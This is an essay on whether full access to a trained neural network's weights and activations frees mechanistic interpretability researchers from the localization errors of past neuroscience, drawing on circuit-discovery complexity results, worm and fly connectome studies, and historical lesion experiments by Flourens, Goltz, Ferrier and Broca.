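# Does complete access to a neural network's internals remove the causes of past localization errors?

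## Localization claims and two kinds of error

Localization means assigning a function to a particular part of a system, such as speech to a patch of the left frontal lobe or a chemical reaction to a structure inside the cell. Biologists and neuroscientists have made such assignments for more than two centuries, and many were wrong. In some cases, a different part performed the function, or several parts performed it together. In others, no part performed it, because the function was a bad description of what the system does.

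Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, now make claims of the same form about artificial systems, and much can depend on them. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this error. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. If they had identified the wrong neurons, a repair aimed at those neurons would probably have failed, or worked only on the test images.

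Interpretability researchers often hear that the history of brain science should make them cautious. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw this warning from research on single cells. Around 1970, neuroscientists offered cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects. Later researchers explained representation by patterns across many cells, and then by how those patterns change over time and how other regions use them. Hu and colleagues find much the same sequence in research on image classifiers. From 2014 onward, researchers reported units that detect objects, and by 2018 others had shown that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it.

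The usual reply is that interpretability researchers can see everything. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a founder of the field, points out that a neuroscientist records from some of the cells in an animal that will die, whereas a network researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, look up the strength of every connection, and switch off or alter any neuron. Olah concludes only that researchers should exploit these advantages. The claim that the old mistakes came from poor instruments, and so need not worry anyone who has perfect ones, goes beyond that conclusion.

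The image classifiers provide some evidence against that step. Researchers had ample data about them but still had to correct the inference from selectivity to importance. They did so within about four years, while a comparable correction in neuroscience took well over a decade. The comparison is loose because the later researchers could learn from the neuroscience. Complete access, meaning the ability to read and set every weight and activation of a network on any input, as often as wished, therefore seems to help with localization errors without eliminating them. The next question is which errors it removes.

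### Decomposition and localization

The standard account of how scientists make these assignments comes from *Discovering Complexity*, in which the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied historical cases from cell biology, genetics and neuroscience and identified two habits of research. Decomposition divides a system into parts, or a capacity into simpler operations. Localization then assigns particular functions to particular parts. For example, reading a word aloud might break down into recognizing the letters, retrieving the pronunciation and moving the mouth. A neuroscientist who says that a certain stretch of cortex retrieves the pronunciation has matched one of these operations to a part of the brain.

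A direct localization assigns a whole capacity to one part, as when someone speaks of "the language center". Ylikoski explains in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that even a correct direct localization is unsatisfying, because it identifies what produces the effect but not how, so the original question comes up again inside the part. A complex localization first breaks the capacity into component operations and then assigns those to different parts that interact. This allows more than critics of localization tend to assume. The parts responsible for an operation need not lie next to each other, one part may serve many tasks, and the processing need not run in a straight line from input to output. However, each part's contribution must make sense when someone studies that part separately.

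That requirement assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the system is nearly decomposable. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon used this term for a system whose parts behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another only in aggregate over the long run. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* retells Simon's example of a building with well-insulated rooms. Each room soon settles to its own temperature, almost regardless of its neighbors, and the temperature evens out across the building only later. An engineer can therefore study one room at a time. If the walls were made of wire mesh, the engineer could learn little about a room's heater from that room's temperature.

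Brains may be less decomposable than Simon's picture allows. Bechtel points out that the visual system has as many connections running backward through its supposed stages as forward, and still more running sideways. He concludes that regions specialize, but that what a region does varies with what the others are doing. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, go further and argue that neuroscience already contains good explanations in which both decomposition and localization fail. If they are right about some system, a researcher who insists on finding the part responsible will go wrong, however well she can measure the system.

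Bechtel and Richardson describe decomposition and localization as heuristics, shortcuts that save effort but go wrong systematically where their assumptions are false. In Ylikoski's summary, the sensible procedure is to start with a simple localization and learn from how it fails. The failure may show that the researcher has divided the capacity wrongly or not finely enough. If failures continue, the capacity itself may need redescribing. Researchers can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and better access to the system should help them do so.

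### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Each of its basic units, called neurons, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Designers choose the number of neurons and how they are arranged in layers, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. A large model has billions of weights. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares them to a compiled computer program, a string of ones and zeros that a machine can run but a person can hardly read.

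Most language models have a design called the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Every layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. Heads and neurons do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, so that after $L$ layers the vector for a token is

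$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's neurons. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each component takes the sum as it stands at that point for its input, and the model computes its prediction of the next token from the final total.

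The formula makes localization look easier than it is. Each head's contribution is a separate term that a researcher can subtract exactly. But every component works on the sum built up by the previous components, so removing one term also changes many of the later ones.

Researchers have two main ways of testing what a component does. In ablation, they replace its activation with zero, its average value or its value on another input, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a model is given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". A researcher runs it again with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the likely answer. She then copies the activation of one attention head from the second run into the first. If the prediction moves from "Mary" toward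 "John", that head carries some of the information about who gave the drink.

Researchers used experiments of this sort to trace the task to a group of interacting attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Hu and colleagues use the result as their example of a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behavior. Rabiza notes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that circuits form during training and that designers do not lay them out in advance as distinct parts. Researchers therefore have to propose where a circuit begins and ends. The same is true of features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activations taken to stand for one property, such as the language of a text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and attention heads often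 do not match any single meaningful role, which is why researchers turned to features.

A network's code therefore gives an undisputed decomposition into layers, heads, neurons and weights, but it does not specify how the network's abilities divide into operations. A researcher who calls one neuron a car detector is making something like a direct localization, and one who describes a circuit in which each group of heads has a different job is making a complex one.

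### Errors of access and conceptual errors

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the network researcher's position as strange. She can observe the system exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene anywhere to any precision, yet she does not understand it. The paper compares her to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body. The comparison suggests sorting real biologists' mistakes by whether they would still have happened with a perfect record and perfect interventions.

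An error of access is one the investigator would have avoided with complete access to the system he studied. If he would still have made the error, it is conceptual, and lies in the question he asked, the categories he used or the rule he used to draw conclusions from evidence. The test imagines better data and tools but leaves his way of thinking unchanged. If it also gave him perfect judgement, he would make no errors at all, and the test could not distinguish the two kinds.

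*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a clear example of missing access. It compares two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs. In one, the signal passes from input to output through every other unit, and in the other it follows a single path. An experimenter who can only set the input and observe the output cannot tell them apart, however many trials she runs, and if she guesses which units carry the signal, she may well be wrong. If she can also record one interior unit, even with a noisy sensor, about 17 trials give her odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network. If she can record all four units, she needs about four trials.

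Most cases are less clear-cut, and a hypothetical example shows why. A tenant who knows nothing about electricity finds that the ceiling light goes out whenever he removes a certain fuse and comes back on when he puts it back. He concludes that the fuse is the source of the light.

He may be making an error of access, thinking that the fuse produces the light because it is the only part he can examine. The lamp is behind a frosted panel and the wires are inside the walls. If he could measure the current, heat and light at every point in the circuit, he would see that the light comes from the bulb's filament and not the fuse, and he would drop the idea.

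Suppose someone pulls a fuse, sees the light go out, and concludes that the fuse produces the light, because he assumes that the source of an effect is whatever part abolishes the effect when removed. Even perfect instruments won't correct him, since the light will go out every time he repeats the test. The same rule would also pick out the switch, the filament, and every length of wire between them, but he has no reason to test those if he believes he has already found his answer. This is a conceptual error. To correct it, he has to distinguish the functions involved in lighting the room: something delivers current, something turns current into light, and something cuts the supply when the current grows dangerous. The fuse performs the last function, but a flawless record of a whole year might not contain one instance of it. Complete access would let him overload the circuit and watch the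 fuse cut the supply, but only if he thought to try it.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using maps of brain damage in stroke patients as an outside standard for judging which computations in a language model are essential, on the grounds that lesions (damage to living tissue) show what a task requires. These maps are informative, since the location of the damage alone predicts over 60 percent of the variation in how severe a patient's lasting language loss is. But a part can be necessary for a task without performing it, as a fuse is necessary for a light but doesn't produce the light. Knowing that a part is necessary is good evidence about what will fail without it, but much weaker evidence about what the part does.

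Both versions of the tenant do and say the same things in the hall, but they have different reasons for their belief. For a scientist who died a century ago, those reasons can be hard to establish. Good data also sometimes change how people think. For example, a tenant who sees the light begin at the filament may give up his rule on the spot. We have to judge how much an imaginary investigator would rethink, so the verdicts that depend on this are also matters of judgement.

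In *Two Common Errors in Explaining Biological and Psychological Phenomena*, Bechtel (1982) shows how closely the two kinds of error can be connected. He defines functional localization errors as assigning to a part a function it cannot perform by itself, and he traces most of them to reliance on one type of evidence. That reliance is a problem of access if the other type of evidence was out of reach, but a fault in reasoning if it was available and nobody thought it relevant. Most of the historical episodes involve some of both: the conclusions that Flourens, Goltz and Broca drew from damaged brains, the search for the agents of fermentation and respiration in the cell, and Gall's map of the mental faculties.

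## What complete access to a network includes

The case for setting the old mistakes aside is a short argument:

1. Biologists and neuroscientists made localization errors because they had limited access to the systems they studied.
2. Researchers have complete access to trained networks.
3. So researchers who study networks need not repeat those errors.

We can test the claim about causes against historical cases, where every conceptual error counts against it. Whether access to networks is complete depends on facts about software and about who holds a model's weights. The mistakes that network researchers make today bear less directly on the conclusion, because it says only that the errors *need not* recur. A researcher may have access but fail to use it because she doesn't think of the right test or doesn't have time to run it.

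### Olah's six advantages

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah supports the second premise with six advantages he has over a neuroscientist. The first two are that he has complete recordings and knows the connection strengths, whereas a neuroscientist who has mapped a brain's wiring still does not know which connections excite and which inhibit. His recordings also contain no noise, and the neurons have not changed when he returns to them later.

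Olah's third advantage is that designers give many neurons in image networks the same weights, so copies of one detector repeat across the whole picture. He estimates that the early visual stages of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. One patient person can examine all 1,000. The advantage is smaller in language models. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but even GPT-2 small has 36,864 distinct neurons.

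The fourth advantage helps separate causes from correlations. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the whole head, an ear, or a watermark that happens to appear on dog photographs. A researcher can start from random noise and adjust the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so if only an eye appears, the neuron is probably an eye detector. Olah cautions that the result also depends on the constraints the researcher imposes to keep the image from dissolving into noise.

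Researchers can also intervene on a network easily. They have removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and made a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Others rebuilt a large piece of a network from scratch and inserted it into a model. Everyone can also work on the same network. Olah's collaborators all know neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reads about a cell in someone else's monkey can never examine that cell herself.

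### Reading, setting, repeating and knowing the rule

These advantages rest on four abilities, and researchers who study living tissue can have some of them without the others. A network researcher can *read* activations and *set* them. She can also *repeat* a run exactly, because the same input gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so any larger difference between two runs comes from whatever she changed. And if she *knows the rule* each unit follows, she can calculate what the unit would do in circumstances nobody has recorded.

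Biologists have come closest to this position with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. They published most of its wiring diagram in 1986 and have filled in gaps since. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described such diagrams as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the effects its neurons have on one another. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, or about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence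 each other, and pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to show one. But many directly connected pairs showed no reliable effect, and the simulation predicted almost no effect for some pairs that had strong ones. Across all pairs, it predicted the size of the response worse than guessing the average every time. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements, the agreement improved but stayed poor.

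Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemical messengers that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they aren't connected to. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, those responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. They also found that responses to the same stimulation could vary in size, timing and even sign from one trial to the next.

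Complete access to a network includes more than the worm's complete diagram does. The diagram omits the strengths of the connections, the rule that each cell follows and a whole channel of communication. In a network, the weights and the input together determine every activation, and every influence of one component on another passes through an operation in the code. The worm is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when people cite it, as they sometimes do, to argue that complete access to a network will explain little. A biologist who could not see RID's messengers might assign a function to the wrong cell, but nobody can make that error of access about a network, because it has no such hidden channel.

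Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of 45,669 neurons with connections copied from the fruit fly's wiring diagram. They did not know how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong a single synapse is, so they estimated these 734 unknown numbers by training the model to detect motion in videos. The trained models correctly predicted whether cells prefer brightening or dimming for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and also predicted which cells respond to the direction of movement. With random numbers in place of the trained ones, the model still predicted the brightening and dimming preferences well but did poorly on direction.

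The wiring therefore carried a good deal of information about function, but Lappalainen and colleagues also needed to know that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. That knowledge came from decades of experiments on flies, not from the diagram. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, tried the harder task of inferring an unknown function from structure. He predicted from the pattern of connections that six little-studied cell types help the fly see shapes. Experimenters can test this prediction by recording from those cells, but they have not yet done so.

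### What access does not supply

A network researcher with all four abilities still has to make choices, including which inputs to try. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token texts. She can run the model on any one of them, but only on a tiny fraction of the total.

A small sample can mislead a researcher badly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in small image networks in the usual way, by removing components as long as the rest gave nearly the same output on a sample of images. Each circuit looked correct on every image used to find it. The researchers then used a program that can prove statements about networks to check whether each circuit still matched the full network when the images changed very slightly. The share of circuits that passed was 46.5 percent in a network that classifies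 small color photographs and 9.5 percent in a network trained on TaxiNet, a set of runway images for guiding aircraft on the ground.

The researcher also has to decide whether to treat each attention head, each neuron, or each direction in the residual stream as one unit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that searches for circuits depend on this choice, and usually on the assumption that each unit performs exactly one operation. Reading the weights does not settle this choice. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) says that every weight and activation of a network is easy to observe, and that the challenge is to determine what those values represent. For example, the weights leading into a car detector in InceptionV1 show windows above and wheels below, but a researcher can see this only if she already knows which earlier neurons respond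 to windows and which to wheels.

Even a correct calculation with the weights can hide one neuron's influence on another. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Certain neurons two layers earlier excite them when the fine texture is on one side and inhibit them when it is on the other. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of the intervening layers to find the overall connection, the two effects canceled, and the earlier neurons seemed to have no influence.

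The third choice is which behavior to explain, since a network's weights do not include a list of its abilities. Lappalainen and colleagues had to specify motion detection as their model's task. Similarly, a researcher who looks for the heads that track who gave the drink has already assumed that the model tracks the giver.

Complete access to a trained network also does not include its training history. The final weights do not record which examples shaped them or in what order. A component may be left over from an early stage of training, when it did a job that other components have since taken over. To check this, a researcher needs the training data and copies of the network saved during training, which she may not have even if she has every final weight.

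Many researchers do not have the weights either, because companies that sell the use of a model usually keep them private. Outsiders can send text and read the reply, but they cannot record or change anything in between. For localization, they are worse off than a neuroscientist with an electrode. Like the experimenter who could not distinguish two small networks with identical outputs, they cannot solve the problem by running more trials. The second premise of the argument from access is therefore true of a company's own staff and of anyone who studies a model with published weights, but false of most people who study the leading commercial systems.

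### Why possible tests may not be feasible

Complete access lets a researcher run any test as often as she wishes, but each test takes time. Suppose she wants the smallest set of components that can produce a behavior without the others. Each component is either in the set or out of it, so $n$ components give $2^n$ possible sets. For 12 neurons, that is 4,096 sets, which a computer can test in a morning. For 100 attention heads, fewer than the 144 in GPT-2 small, it is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ sets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

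Testing components one at a time takes much less computation, but it can give the wrong answer. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network whose inputs and components are all either on or off. Three of its components feed an output that is on when an odd number of them are on. One component copies input B, and the other two both copy input A. The two copies of A cancel, so the output equals B. If a researcher removes either copy of A, the output is wrong whenever A is on. If she removes the component that copies B, the output is always off. She concludes that all three are necessary, but the network would still work perfectly if she removed both copies of A together.

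A large number of possibilities does not prove that a search is hard. A computer can alphabetize 100 names instantly without trying every ordering, even though the names have far more orderings than 100 heads have subsets. However, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network, provided that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, is true. A method is "fast" here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

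Their proof turns another hard problem into a search for a circuit. Suppose that someone has a list of which guests at a large party know each other, and asks whether any four of them are all mutual acquaintances. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a circuit of 12 neurons can reproduce the network's output exactly when such a foursome exists (four guests, six pairs and the two extra neurons). In general, a group of $k$ mutual acquaintances corresponds to a circuit of size

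$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2.$$

A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find the largest group of mutual acquaintances in any crowd. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can do that for every crowd.

The result holds whether the circuit has to match the network on only one input or on all of them. Restricting the search to small circuits does not remove the difficulty. Under a second, similar conjecture (FPT ≠ W[1]), Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method can keep its running time manageable as the network grows, even if that time is allowed to grow explosively with the size of the circuit. A fast method also cannot guarantee a circuit arbitrarily close in size to the smallest one, or one that exceeds it by at most some fixed number of neurons. These theorems do not rule out approximations with larger errors.

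Neuroscientists would face the same obstacle even with perfect instruments. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) imagined a researcher free of the usual experimental difficulties and proved that the problem remained hard, even to approximate. Some of the difficulty that people attribute to poor access to brains may therefore come from the search itself.

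The theorems only rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks designed to encode a hard puzzle. Training may produce networks whose structure makes circuits easier to find. The proofs also concern plain stacks of neurons with a yes-or-no output, which are simpler than a whole transformer, although transformers contain similar stacks. Many useful questions are easier than finding the smallest circuit. For example, checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run.

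Some searches are also quick. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), by the same three authors, identifies a weaker goal, which is to find a circuit that works and includes at least one component it cannot do without. The researcher puts the components in some order and looks for a point where removing the next one breaks a working circuit. Such a point must exist because the network works with no components removed and fails with all of them removed. She tests the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains the break, and so on. For 100 heads, this takes about seven tests. However, the resulting circuit may still contain many heads that contribute nothing.

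Hadad and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to find circuits with stronger guarantees. For the network that classifies color photographs, the ordinary search took about a quarter of a second per circuit. A search that proved at each step that the circuit would keep matching the network under slight changes to the image took about 50 minutes. The resulting circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them passed the check, as the method ensures. Part of the approach relies on solving another problem that is hard in the worst case, but existing programs often solved it. This is some evidence that the worst-case difficulty does not always arise in practice, though the networks were small, and the tools for proving such statements cannot yet handle the largest models.

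For now, hardness is a reason to distrust any claim to have found *the* smallest circuit in a large model, and a weaker reason to doubt a claim that a particular head matters. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the ability to observe and perturb everything may be overvalued. That seems too strong, since nobody could run even the seven quick tests without it.

### Whether a complete description amounts to understanding

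These difficulties don't refute Olah's optimism, which is mostly about how networks compare with brains. He wrote in 2021 that the weights and the rule for each neuron are, in principle, all researchers need to reason their way to an understanding, though he called the work tricky. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference in Lisbon, reports that Olah told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand the brain either. The neuroscientist, though still more interested in worms, agreed with him about the models.

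In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept that a network is far easier to study than a brain, but doubt that access leads to understanding. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can understand every line. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

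Lillicrap and Kording explain this in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, although people have long written instruction books for it. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognizing objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from anything simpler. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts has to store them somewhere, and a summary that leaves them out will not work. They conclude that scientists should study how networks and brains learn, since the rules of learning are short.

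Lillicrap and Kording give a strong argument against expecting a short account of a whole network, but a localization claim is much less ambitious. A researcher might show that certain attention heads carry the name of the giver to the end of the sentence without knowing where the network stores unrelated facts. Whether she can do this depends on how separate the network's parts are, which is the old question of near decomposability. Their argument bears only indirectly on that question.

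In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott attacked the field more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, in which countless parts interact to produce patterns that nobody could predict from the parts alone. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. An explanation that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start from pressure systems rather than molecules.

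They also point to past localization errors. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another collection of texts it responded most strongly to a different kind. A DeepMind team with full access to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, spent months tracing one ability to a group of components, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, yet it produced almost the same pictures after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values.

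These cases suggest that access helps researchers correct mistakes but does not prevent them. The test with random values was decisive and easy to run, whereas no neuroscientist could scramble one stage of an animal's visual system and leave the rest untouched. The months spent on Chinchilla are less encouraging, because they suggest that careful work on large models may take too much labor. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* offers one optimistic reply, that computers could eventually carry out a human researcher's steps efficiently enough to cover even the largest models. That would relieve the shortage of labor, but if those steps include a bad inference, the computers will rapidly repeat it.

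Hu and colleagues concentrate on those inferences. In their view, tools for observing networks have improved so much that the main difficulty is now to decide what the observations show. They begin with the point that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. Activation patching, for instance, can give different answers depending on how she alters the input and how she scores the output. They then set out five questions for her to ask, and to return to as her answers change:

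- Is the neuron, head, circuit or pattern of activity that she is studying the right kind of thing to explain the behavior?
- Does the network use the information that she has found in it?
- What does the component do, beyond making a difference when she changes it?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- Which parts of the explanation stay the same in other networks or under other conditions?

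More data would not be enough to show whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers can often train a small program to read a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. But they have found such properties in networks whose task did not require them, and the program's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the network relies on the property. Neuroscientists met the same problem in human vision. They can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will classify the object. A perfect recording would make these readings more accurate, but to learn whether later steps depend on the information, researchers have to change it and see whether those steps change as expected.

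A researcher studying a network can always run the experiment she needs, which a neuroscientist cannot always do. She still has to realize that she needs it and say beforehand what result would prove her wrong. Hu and colleagues don't specify how much evidence each answer requires, so two careful people could work through all five questions and still disagree about what an attention head does.

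## Crude lesions and exact ablations

For most of the history of brain science, researchers learned what a part of the brain did mainly by studying people and animals that had lost it. A lesion is a crude tool. It usually destroys some neighboring tissue, and it cuts nerve fibers that only pass through the area. Damage from a stroke follows the blood vessels, whose layout has little to do with the borders between functional areas. An investigator who overlooks these problems may assign the damaged area a function that belongs elsewhere.

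### Lesions of uncertain extent

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens made removing brain tissue an experimental method. In the 1820s he cut away the cerebral lobes of pigeons and hens slice by slice. The birds kept their abilities when he removed a moderate amount, whichever side he started from, and lost them all together when he removed more. He concluded that the lobes act as a whole. But his method would tend to hide separate areas if the lobes had any, because each slice may have cut across their borders and taken a little from several areas without removing any one completely.

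Flourens's error seems to come from limited access, because with complete access he could have silenced one small group of cells at a time. But he also had a reason unrelated to his surgical methods. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, he held that mental processes have no separate locations because they are aspects of a unitary spirit. Someone who believes this can interpret almost any pattern of losses as a disturbance of the whole, so better instruments might not have changed his mind.

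When the International Medical Congress met in London in August 1881, researchers still disagreed about whether movement and the senses had their own areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory* (Tyler and Malessa, 2000) describes how Friedrich Goltz, from Strasbourg, and David Ferrier, from London, presented their experiments there to an audience of 3,000. Goltz denied that such areas existed, while Ferrier argued that they did.

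*Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, an unsigned account from 1882, describes the methods of Goltz and Ferrier. Goltz first washed the cortex away with a powerful jet of water and later used a rotating drill. He brought a dog from which he believed he had removed most of both hemispheres, including all the supposed motor and sensory areas. It was a little clumsy but otherwise seemed nearly normal. Ferrier had burned away small areas of monkeys' brains with a hot wire, using antiseptics to prevent infection. One of his monkeys had lost its left motor area in January and had been unable to use its right arm since. Another took no notice when someone fired percussion caps next to its head.

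The two men then agreed to have the dog and the paralyzed monkey killed, and a committee of four took the brains for detailed study. Onlookers could already see that Ferrier's lesion was where he had said it would be. Goltz's dog still had a considerable amount of cortex, including parts of what Ferrier called the motor area. Goltz had been wrong about what he had removed because he could not inspect the living dog's brain, and a modern scan would have prevented the error.

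But the leftover cortex probably does not explain why the dog could walk. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reviews the later evidence. The physiologist Charles Sherrington examined dogs whose nerve tract from the cortex to the spinal cord had degenerated almost completely on both sides, and they could still run and leap. Rats, cats and dogs keep much of their movement even without any cortex. In monkeys and humans, some fibers of this tract connect directly to the cells that drive the muscles, but in most other mammals they mainly end on intermediate cells. Goltz's dog would therefore have walked even after a perfect lesion, without needing the recovery that many lesioned animals show.

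Ferrier warned against drawing general conclusions from dogs. Better surgery would not have corrected the wider mistake of expecting the motor cortex to do the same thing in every mammal, nor would it have shown which abilities to test. In an experiment by Lopes and colleagues, rats without a motor cortex crossed an obstacle course as well as intact rats on many measures. They had clear difficulty only when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed.

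Paul Broca, the surgeon who placed speech in the left frontal lobe, did not know the extent of his patients' lesions because he chose not to cut their brains open. In 1861 he examined two men who had lost their speech. Leborgne could say only "tan", and Lelong had five words left. After they died, Broca found damage in both men toward the back of the lowest fold of the frontal lobe. He wrote that an intact fold "seems indispensable to the exercise of the faculty of articulate language". He preserved both brains in alcohol for a museum.

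Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007) scanned the preserved brains of Leborgne and Lelong for *Paul Broca's historic cases*. Leborgne's left hemisphere had shrunk to as little as half the width of the right. The damage had destroyed the insula, a region folded beneath the surface, and the whole length of a major fiber tract that connects the front and back of the brain. Lelong's deep damage was much smaller, but it included the same tract. In *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, Elimari and Lafargue (2020) cite an estimate of 55 to 77 percent damage to three tracts serving Broca's region, based on a reconstruction of Leborgne's brain.

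Damage limited to Broca's area usually leaves a patient mute or with distorted speech for only a few weeks. Dronkers and colleagues therefore doubt that damage there alone explains the two men's lasting loss of speech. Broca had reasoned that because the frontal damage was the most conspicuous, it was probably the oldest and had caused the oldest symptom. A scan would have removed his premise, but it could not have shown which damaged part mattered, because both men had lost some of the frontal fold and some of the tract. Finding that out would have required damaging each one separately. Complete access to a network makes this possible, so this error, too, came mainly from a lack of access.

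Broca's successors made a further mistake by applying results about one patch of cortex to a slightly different patch under the same name. Textbooks now use "Broca's area" for the back third of the fold, but the worst surface damage in Leborgne's brain was in the middle third, and Lelong's lesion spared the front part of the modern area. Network researchers can avoid this confusion because the third head in layer 7 is the same head in every copy of a model.

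### Severed fibers and blood vessels

Experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, are the clearest example of an error of access. For decades, neuroscientists thought this region held back outdated and emotional responses, because monkeys without it kept choosing an object that no longer brought them food and readily reached past a toy snake that frightened other monkeys. In these experiments, surgeons removed the region by aspiration, or sucking the tissue out, which also removes any nerve fibers passing through it.

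In *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013) made the lesions in seven monkeys with a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares the fibers passing through. They estimated from brain scans that the toxin had destroyed 77 percent of the region on average, about as much as aspiration had in earlier monkeys. In the main test, each monkey learned which of two objects earned food, and the experimenters then switched the reward between the objects nine times. The monkeys with toxin lesions adapted as quickly as 12 unoperated monkeys, whereas three monkeys from the earlier aspiration experiments had made far more errors. The toxin group was also as afraid of the snake as the unoperated monkeys were.

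The toxin did have an effect. Normal monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food start to prefer objects that earn them a different one. Both lesion groups shifted their preferences much less. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to contribute to updating the value of things, but not to the abilities it was best known for.

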